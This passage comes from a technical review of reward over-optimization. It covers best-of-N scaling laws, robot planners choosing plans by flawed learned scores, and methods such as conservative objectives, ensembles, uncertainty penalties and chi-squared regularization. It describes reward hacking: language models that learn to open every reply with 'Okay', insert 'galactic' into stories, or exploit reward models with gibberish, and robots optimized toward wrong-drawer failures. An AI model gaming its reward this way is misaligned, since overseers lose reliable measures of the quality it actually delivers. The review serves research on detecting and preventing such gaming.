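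Gao and colleagues had no clean formula for the effect of more training data. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, derived one from a simplified model in which the values of responses are independent and normally distributed. With M comparisons and a KL limit of K, the best achievable gain grows roughly as

√min(ln M, K)

Once K passes about ln M, further search brings no gain and risks over-optimization. More data helps only slowly because of the logarithm. Going from 600 comparisons to 300,000 raises √ln M by only 40%. In experiments over that range, with a 70-billion-parameter gold model, the formula fitted the peak gains closely, although ln M without the square root fitted almost as well in some settings.

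The true value doesn't always rise and then fall. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) gives the simple case of a score that is too high by the same amount for every response. Such a score ranks responses perfectly, so best-of-N selection does no harm, however large N is. The paper also describes a 2025 analysis by Khalaf and colleagues, in which the true value can also fall immediately, or fall and then improve. The outcome depends on whether the score's errors favour the responses that a search selects.

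### A robot planner that chooses among 256 plans

The closest test of MIRI's worry about plans comes from robotics. *Goodhart in the Planner* (Bakshi and Bose, 2026) studies simulated robots that search for plans with a high learned score. In two of the main tasks, a body runs or hops (HalfCheetah and Hopper), and in three others, a robot arm opens a drawer, slides a plate or opens a window.

Each robot starts with a copied policy, a controller trained to imitate recorded behaviour. At each step, the planner makes 256 noisy variations of what this policy would do over the next 20 steps. It scores them, averages them with more weight on the high scorers, and carries out the first action of the average. A "temperature" setting controls the strength of the search. At high temperatures all the plans count about equally, and at very low ones almost all the weight goes to the top scorer. The planner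 predicts the result of each plan with the simulator itself, so the learned score is the most likely cause of any failure. As a check, Bakshi and Bose ran the same search with the true reward in place of the learned score.

The learned scores came from comparisons between pairs of clips. Crowd workers had labelled 2,000 pairs for each of the two moving bodies. For the arm, a program with deliberate noise labelled up to 2,000 pairs per task. The two authors also labelled some drawer and plate pairs themselves, without knowing which clip had the higher true return (the total true reward over an episode).

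| Task and labels | Copied policy | Perfect scorer, hard search | Learned score, gentle search | Learned score, hard search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HalfCheetah, 2,000 crowd | 412 | 980 | 480 | 262 |
| Hopper, 2,000 crowd | 502 | 396 | 468 | 356 |
| Drawer, 500 synthetic | 898 | 1,090 | 707 | 504 |
| Drawer, 300 human | 898 | 1,090 | 851 | 216 |
| Plate, 500 synthetic | 1,111 | 1,139 | 950 | 436 |

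*Average true return, from Bakshi and Bose.*

On the drawer task with human labels, hard search produced a return 76% lower than the copied policy's. It opened the drawer in none of 20 runs, while the copied policy had opened it in all 10 of its runs. Yet the learned scores had done well on the usual test, ranking the better clip higher in 75% to 97% of pairs held back from training. The scorer used in the failed drawer runs had the highest accuracy, 97%.

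Results with the perfect scorer show that search itself was harmful only on Hopper, where the robot often fell over after the 20 steps that a plan covered. With a learned score, search helped on the window task at every number of labels tried. On the drawer task, 2,000 synthetic labels were enough for hard search to beat gentle search, but on the plate task hard search was still far behind with that many. Within each task, returns roughly followed the type of curve that Gao and colleagues had fitted to best-of-N. Returns on HalfCheetah and Hopper rose before falling, whereas those on the drawer and plate tasks fell from the start.

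Held-out accuracy did not reveal the problem because it was measured on recorded clips, while the planner has to rank its own variations. The 500-label drawer scorer was 88% accurate on held-out pairs, but its scores for the planner's 256 plans had a correlation of only 0.07 with the plans' true returns. The planner also depended most on the close cases that people find hardest to judge. In 55 of the 300 drawer pairs, the labeller couldn't tell which clip was better. When Bakshi and Bose removed those pairs and ordered the rest correctly, hard search still never opened the drawer. When they ordered all 300 correctly, it succeeded in 6 runs out of 10.

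### How much a search can guarantee

Bakshi and Bose also proved a bound on the harm that errors in the score can do. Without a search, each of N plans has a weight of 1/N. A search changes the weight of plan i to wᵢ/N, so wᵢ is above 1 if the search favours the plan and 0 if it discards it. The apparent gain is the resulting rise in the average learned score, and the true gain is the rise in the average true return. If eᵢ is the learned score of plan i minus its true return, and ē is the average error, then

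apparent gain − true gain = average of (wᵢ − 1)(eᵢ − ē)

An error that is the same for every plan drops out. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, the average of a product is at most the root-mean-square of one factor times that of the other. Therefore

true gain ≥ apparent gain − σ·s

Here σ is the standard deviation of the errors, and s is the distance moved, the square root of the average of (wᵢ − 1)². The square of s is the chi-squared divergence between the new weights and equal weights. If a search keeps the best k of the N plans and weights them equally, s = √(N/k − 1).

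Take 256 plans whose learned scores are normally distributed with a spread of 1, and suppose the errors have a spread of 0.5. The single best plan scores about 2.8 above average, but choosing it means moving a distance of about 16. The bound is 2.8 − 0.5 × 16 = −5.2, so it guarantees no gain at all. Averaging over the top quarter gives an apparent gain of only about 1.27, but the distance is about 1.73, and the guaranteed true gain is about 0.4. (A quantilizer set to the top 25% draws from the same plans.)

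In the worst case for choosing the single best plan, the scorer overrates one plan by 8 points and is exactly right about the other 255. The errors still have a spread of only 0.5, but that plan can get the highest score even though its true return is 5.2 below average, which makes it the kind of edge case MIRI worried about.

If the scorer never makes such rare, enormous mistakes, the penalty for hard search is much smaller. For errors with thin tails, like those of a normal distribution, the penalty is at most σ√(2·KL). Choosing one plan out of 256 has a KL of 5.5, so the penalty in the example falls from 8 to about 1.7, and the best plan has a guaranteed gain of more than 1. Whether hard search is safe depends on the tail of the error distribution, which is hard to estimate from an ordinary test set.

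Bakshi and Bose showed that no smaller penalty is valid if one knows only the spread of the errors, σ. They also found the weighting with the best guarantee, which discards plans below a cut-off score and weights the rest in proportion to how far they exceed it. The search is stronger when σ is small. If σ is as large as the spread of the learned scores, no weighting guarantees a gain, and the best choice is not to search.

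The guarantee applies only to choosing a plan at a single moment. A robot that replans at every step can still incur losses that don't appear in any 20-step plan, and these made up most of the loss on the plate task.

### Repairs for the planner

A planner needs an estimate of σ to use the bound. Bakshi and Bose estimated it by taking 100 pairs of the planner's own plans, ranking each pair by true return, and counting how often the learned score gave the same order. An agreement rate c implies a correlation of about sin(π(c − ½)). At 75% agreement, the correlation is 0.71 and σ is 0.71 times the spread of the scores. If agreement is 50% or lower, the planner doesn't search.

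With this rule, the robot succeeded in every run on the drawer and plate tasks and kept 86% to 94% of the copied policy's return. But its return was slightly lower than when all 256 plans were given equal weight, 840 against 852 on the drawer and 959 against 1,051 on the plate. On these tasks the rule mainly prevented damage. It did better than the copied policy on Hopper and worse on HalfCheetah. On the window task, it lost some of the benefit of searching.

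A deployed robot has no access to true returns, so a person would have to rank the pairs. When the author whose labels had trained the drawer scorer ranked them, the drawer opened in only 5 of 10 runs, compared with all 10 when the other author did. Someone who shares the scorer's mistakes can't correct them, although in this case adjusting for the many pairs the first author had called ties also raised the result to 10 of 10.

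Other fixes worked only in some cases. Automatic temperature settings gave the best returns on HalfCheetah and Hopper. Lowering a plan's score when five scorers disagreed about it raised the return on the drawer task from 504 to 801 with synthetic labels, but with human labels the drawer opened in only 1 of 10 runs.

Labelling the planner's own behaviour helped most. Bakshi and Bose replaced half of the 500 synthetic drawer labels with labels on clips of the planner at work, and the return from hard search rose from 504 to 834. Adding the penalty for disagreement raised it to 975, above the copied policy's 898 and level with the result from 2,000 ordinary labels. They tried this on only one task, and all their main experiments used small networks in simulation, but the problem persisted when the scorer worked from camera images. That scorer was 87% accurate on held-out pairs, yet hard search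 opened the drawer in only 1 of 10 runs.

### When success and failure rise together

Luo, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *CRITICHACK*, found a failure that is easier to miss than the one in the earlier drawer experiments, which anyone watching the robot would have noticed. They trained a simulated robot to open the middle drawer of a cabinet, using scores from Robometer, a reward model that judges camera images. The success rate rose by 10.2 percentage points, but the rate of failures from opening the wrong drawer rose by 10.9 points. Training on the simulator's own record of task completion raised success by 13.9 points and left wrong-drawer failures almost unchanged.

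Robometer separated successes from failures well overall, because most failures involved little progress and were easy to recognize. But it barely distinguished the right drawer from the wrong one. Both outcomes scored far above the usual failed attempt, so training made both more common. Luo and colleagues used this explanation to predict which of three block arrangements would cause the same problem in a stacking task. Training raised the share of runs that stacked the wrong block from 20% to 69% in that arrangement, but did not raise it in the other two.

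The drawer result also appeared on a physical robot, where wrong-drawer failures rose from 8.3% to 24.2% of trials. The fix was to redraw the camera images with every object that the instruction didn't name back in its starting position, and to score those images instead, so that opening the wrong drawer earned nothing. In simulation, success then rose by 14.1 points and wrong-drawer failures by only 1.9. On the physical robot, wrong-drawer failures were 10.8% of trials.

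## Methods that mark down unfamiliar options or limit the search

Labelling what a search finds, as in the drawer experiment, isn't always possible. Someone designing proteins or aircraft may have only a fixed set of past designs with their measured results, and testing each new design may be slow, expensive or dangerous. They can instead lower the score of unfamiliar designs without testing them, or keep the search near ordinary ones.

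### Training on what the search finds

Trabucco, Kumar and colleagues (2021), in *Conservative Objective Models for Effective Offline Model-Based Optimization*, lowered the score exactly where a search would go. Each training step takes a real design and applies 50 steps of gradient ascent, which are small changes that each raise the current learned score. Training then pushes the score down at the design it has reached and up on the real designs. If f(x) is the learned score of design x and y is its measured value, training minimizes

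½ · average of (f(x) − y)² over real designs + α · (average f over designs reached − average f over real designs)

The first part keeps the score accurate on the data, and α sets the strength of the correction. If α is too small, overrated designs stay overrated, and if it is too large, every new design scores below the real ones and the search can't move away from them. The right α depends on the scale of the measured values, so Trabucco and colleagues fixed a limit on the gap between the two averages and let training adjust α to keep the gap within it. To propose a new design, the method starts from the best real one and takes the same 50 steps, which keeps it in the region where training has lowered the score.

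They proved that, for a large enough α, the average learned score of the designs reached is no higher than their average true value. The proof assumes that the true value changes at a limited rate as the design changes, and it replaces the neural network with a simplified mathematical model of one. The result covers only averages, so one design can still be badly overrated if several others are underrated.

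On seven design benchmarks, the method's average normalized score was 0.985, compared with 0.852 for the best rival and 0.750 for plain gradient ascent. It did best on tasks with many variables, such as choosing the 5,126 weights of a robot controller. On DNA sequences of eight letters, plain gradient ascent scored slightly higher (0.977 against 0.945), though the difference is within the noise. Each method proposed 128 designs, and only the best one counted toward its score. That suits a laboratory that can test all 128, but not a factory that needs every burrito to be safe, because a method could score highly even if the other 127 were poisonous.

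*Adversarial Training of Reward Models* (Bukharin, Qian and colleagues, 2025) later applied similar training to reward models for language. It trained an attacker, a language model rewarded for writing responses that one reward model scores highly and a second scores very low. The attacker found a different weakness in each of three leading reward models. One gave high scores to responses that only repeated the prompt, another to long texts with gibberish in the middle, and the third to text without punctuation. People agreed that the attacker's response was worse than the ordinary one in 79% to 100% of the sampled pairs.

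Bukharin and colleagues then added about 1,000 of these responses to the training data as the rejected answers in comparisons, retrained the reward model, and repeated the process once. A language model could then train for two to three times as many steps before its quality fell, although its best quality rose only a little. Adding more attacks made the results worse, probably because the attacks were too alike. The procedure tripled the computation required, and it can miss any error that both reward models share.

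Stronger training of this kind can reduce accuracy on ordinary text. In *Unifying Adversarial Robustness and Training Across Text Scoring Models* (2026), language models trained against hardened reward models drifted less and wrote responses that a judging model preferred. But the most hardened reward model fitted ordinary held-out data worse than the original.

A harder test is whether a reward model resists new exploits after learning from earlier ones. In *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Preference Reward Models with Evolving Penalties*, Baldo, Farinhas and colleagues (2026) trained a language model to write counselling replies, using a reward model based on psychologists' preferences. The share of replies beginning with "Okay" rose from almost none to about 60%. In a story-writing experiment, almost every story ended up containing "galactic", whatever the prompt.

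The researchers collected the bad habits from the counselling run and built about 15,000 comparisons that ranked a reply with none of them above a reply with at least one. They added these to the roughly 30,000 original comparisons and retrained the reward model. Its accuracy on test comparisons rose only from 78.48% to 78.61%. When they trained the language model against it, quality again rose and then fell, mostly because the model developed new bad habits. Similarly, when the operators in the burrito example listed botulinum, the learner could still accept ricin.

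Baldo and colleagues' remedy updates its list of rules during training. Every five steps, another language model reads 32 recent responses and may write a rule against a habit that the reward model seems to favour. A judging model checks every response against the current rules, and the response loses half a point for each violation. The final counselling score on an outside benchmark was 3.80 with the rules and 3.37 without them. But a rule can only be written after a habit has appeared, and that delay is acceptable when the habit is saying "Okay" but not when the output is a poison.

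Beigi, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Reward Auditing for Active Detection and Mitigation of Reward Hacking*, trained a detector to recognize exploits from the reward model's internal activity, and reduced the reward for suspicious responses. A detector trained on one kind of task also helped to suppress exploits on others.

### Several judges with the same blind spot

A system can also lower a score that seems unreliable. The usual way is to train several reward models separately and subtract a multiple of their disagreement from their average score. Their scores should differ most where they had little training data.

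Penalizing disagreement between reward models works better for gross exploits than for ordinary responses. Bukharin and colleagues measured how disagreement between two reward models correlated with true value, using a larger reward model as a stand-in for true value. The correlation was −0.70 on the attacker's responses, so high disagreement was a good warning of low value. It was −0.05 on ordinary responses, so the penalty mostly adds noise there.

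Reward models also tend to share errors, because they learn from similar data with similar networks. Afrin and Shihab (2026), in *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking*, worked out what this does to an ensemble. Suppose J judges each make errors with variance σ², and the average correlation between two judges' errors is ρ. Then

variance of the average judge's error = σ² · (1/J + ρ(J − 1)/J)

With five judges and a correlation ρ of 0.5, the variance of their average is 0.6σ², and adding judges cannot bring it below 0.5σ². As ρ rises, the judges disagree less, but their average becomes less accurate.

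Scores alone can't reveal an error that all the judges share. If five judges all give a burrito 9 points, it may deserve 9, or it may deserve 2 and all five overrate it by 7. The judges agree completely in both cases. Afrin and Shihab concluded that an ensemble needs an outside check on quality, such as a program that verifies answers. They also showed that random error in the check looks exactly like an error shared by all the judges, and suggested using two independent checks to tell them apart.

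As with the robot plans, a search does limited damage if the errors have thin tails. Apart from any constant offset, the highest-scoring of K candidates is overrated on average by at most √(2v · ln K), where v measures the spread of the ensemble's error. Going from ten candidates to ten thousand only doubles this bound. Adding judges to the ensemble reduces v, but only down to the spread of the error they all share.

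Ono, Ackermann and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, used one reward model instead of several. They calculated how much its last layer would have to change to move a response's score across the average for responses to the same prompt. In training, they gave less weight to responses for which a small change was enough. This method beat the alternatives in most of their tests, but a response that the reward model overrates by a wide margin can still keep most of its weight.

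### A penalty for unfamiliar responses

Yu, Wu and Block (2026), in *From Curiosity to Caution*, measured unfamiliarity directly. Their method starts with the internal features that a reward model computes when it reads a response. A second, smaller network, the predictor, learns to reproduce those features on typical responses from the language model. It needs no labels. Its predictions should be good for responses like those it trained on and poor for strange ones, so the system uses

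cautious score = reward − λ · (prediction error)²

The weight λ sets how strong the penalty is. Yu and colleagues trained the predictor only on responses to GSM8K, a set of school-level math word problems. They then used best-of-N, with N up to 512, on new GSM8K problems, the harder math problems of MATH-500, and the varied reasoning tasks of BIG-Bench Hard. A small language model with 3 billion parameters generated the responses, and true value was whether the chosen answer was correct.

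| Test | Reward alone | Reward with caution | Familiarity alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 79.3 → 71.5 | 82.6 → 81.1 | 81.3 → 80.3 |
| MATH-500 | 11.5 → 8.5 | 12.3 → 10.1 | 13.6 → 11.9 |
| BIG-Bench Hard | 17.3 → 1.7 | 18.5 → 11.0 | 22.9 → 22.1 |

*Percentage of correct answers at the best N and at N = 512, from Yu and colleagues.*

On GSM8K, caution removed most of the over-optimization. Even at N = 512, it did better than the reward model did at its best N, which an operator wouldn't know in advance. Yu and colleagues say accuracy rises with every increase in N, but in their table it falls 1.5 points from its peak.

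On BIG-Bench Hard, accuracy fell by nine-tenths as N grew. If the reward model's scores carried no information about correctness, best-of-N would amount to a random choice and accuracy would stay level. The fall means that the responses with the very highest scores were wrong more often than typical ones. The penalty for unfamiliarity offset only part of this drop, and removing the reward model altogether doubled accuracy at N = 512, from 11.0% to 22.1%. Pessimism assumes that the score is roughly right on familiar material and needs correcting elsewhere, but here the best weight for the score was apparently close to zero.

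Yu and colleagues think that on unfamiliar problems the reward model gives high scores for surface features of good answers, such as length and numbered steps. In one GSM8K example, a long wrong answer about laundry had the highest reward of 1,000 responses, and caution moved it down to 996th place. The answer also wasn't in the required format, which was common in the predictor's training data, so some of the gain may come from selecting answers in the right format. This seems especially likely on BIG-Bench Hard, where many questions are multiple choice and guessing alone should score above 1.7%.

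The method also works less well when the predictor is too accurate. Larger predictors reproduced the features more accurately but led to worse choices, probably because they could also predict the features of strange responses. On GSM8K at N = 512, the chosen answers were correct 78.4% to 80.2% of the time with larger predictors, compared with 81.3% to 82.2% with smaller ones. Features from a randomly initialized network worked much less well than the reward model's own. But a difference that the reward model's features don't capture can't raise the penalty. The rectangle over weight and length accepted poisoned burritos for the same reason.

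### Limiting how far the search moves

A system can subtract β times its distance from the reference distribution instead of correcting the score. The best solution depends on how the system measures that distance. With a KL penalty, it multiplies the reference probability of each response by a factor proportional to e^(r/β), where r is the response's score. With a chi-squared penalty, the factor is (r − λ)/β for scores above a cut-off λ (a different λ from the one in the caution formula) and zero for the rest. This factor has the same shape as the best weighting that Bakshi and Bose found for robot plans.

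A KL penalty is far more permissive than a chi-squared penalty towards rare responses with very high scores, because the increase in probability it allows grows exponentially with the score. When scores span a range R, a KL penalty can let a response become about e^(R/β) times as likely as before, while adding a chi-squared penalty limits the factor to about 1 + R/β (Huang, Zhan and colleagues, 2024, *Correcting the Mythos of KL-Regularization*).

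Suppose ordinary responses score 0, one response in a million scores 10 by mistake, and β is 0.5. With the KL penalty, that response makes up 99.8% of the output. With the chi-squared penalty, it appears 21 times in a million. In Taylor's measure, this is about 4.4 bits of unnaturalness, compared with 20 under the KL penalty.

A larger β would also restrain the KL version. But Huang and colleagues constructed a case in which every β for KL either allows over-optimization or is far too cautious, while their chi-squared method has a setting that avoids both problems. KL terms are still used. Baldo and colleagues took their KL term from Kimi K2.5, a 2026 model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. Quality still fell in their runs without rules.

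In *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?*, Huang, Block and colleagues (2025) applied the chi-squared penalty to sampling. They first showed why best-of-N must eventually fail as N grows. A larger N makes the sample more likely to contain a good response, but the possible loss from errors in the score grows in proportion to ε√N, where ε is the typical size of those errors on ordinary responses. Even with the best N, the worst-case shortfall from a good comparison policy is roughly ε^(2/3). Their alternative reduces this to roughly ε, which they proved is the best possible. If ε is 0.001, the shortfall drops from about 0.01 to 0.001, ignoring constants.

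Their algorithm draws N responses and uses their scores to find the cut-off λ. It then draws new responses one at a time and accepts each with a probability proportional to its chi-squared factor. N determines only how much computing the system does, and β determines how far its responses can move from the base model's, so extra sampling can't push the result below the guaranteed level. On GSM8K, the algorithm's accuracy held steady as N grew, while best-of-N's fell. Yu and colleagues object that the method seldom beats best-of-N with a well-chosen N, because it penalizes all unusual responses equally, whether or not the reward model is wrong about them.

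### When the errors can be enormous

A KL penalty can fail completely if the learned score is occasionally wrong by a huge amount. Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) proved in *Catastrophic Goodhart* that when scores under the reference distribution are heavy-tailed, some policy achieves an average score as high as you like with a KL divergence as close to zero as you like. A distribution is heavy-tailed if extreme values become rare more slowly than any exponential curve.

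The construction takes the responses that score above a high threshold t and raises their combined probability to c/t, which adds at least about c to the average score. Suppose a share 1/t² of ordinary responses score above t, and c is 10. With a threshold of 1,000, the extreme responses make up 1% of the output and the KL divergence is about 0.08. With a threshold of a million, they make up one response in 100,000 and the KL divergence is about 0.00015, yet the average score still rises by about 10 or more. Almost all the output is unchanged, so if the extreme scores are errors, its true value is no better than before.

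Thin tails prevent this because extreme responses are then so rare that making them more common incurs a large KL penalty. Kwa and colleagues proved that relaxing the KL penalty raises true value without limit if error and true value are independent, both have thin tails, and true value has no upper limit. They acknowledged that error and true value are probably not independent in practice.

The chi-squared divergence works better in this example because it stays at about 100 whatever the threshold, since (c/t)² divided by 1/t² is c². This protection holds as long as the errors have finite variance, which Bakshi and Bose's bound also requires. If the share of responses above t fell only as 1/t^1.5, the variance would be infinite and the chi-squared divergence would also shrink towards zero as t rose.

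Kwa and colleagues found little sign of heavy tails in the two reward models they tested. Scores for 16,000 responses from a chat model were close to normally distributed. They also searched for strings of text with unusually high scores, but a policy that produced the best of these 1% of the time would have raised the average score by less than 0.03, at a KL divergence of about 13 nats. The theorem shows that a bad policy exists but not that training will find it, and no such policy exists if the score has a modest upper limit. The theorem is therefore more a warning about future learned scores than an explanation of the over-optimization that Gao and colleagues measured.

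### Good options that are new

All of these methods also reject good new options. Conservative objective models lower the score of whatever gradient ascent reaches, including real improvements. A predictor that has never seen a certain style of proof will penalize a correct proof in that style as heavily as nonsense. If the one-in-a-million response really deserved its score of 10, a model under the chi-squared penalty would still produce it only 21 times in a million, while a model under the KL penalty would produce it almost every time.

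This matters most in a search for something like a new medicine, where the best candidate may be unlike anything in the data. The weights α, λ and β control the balance, but setting them well requires knowing how wrong the score is on untried options. For example, the best β in Huang and colleagues' sampling method depends on the size of the reward model's errors and on how often the reference distribution already produces good responses. An operator may not know either.
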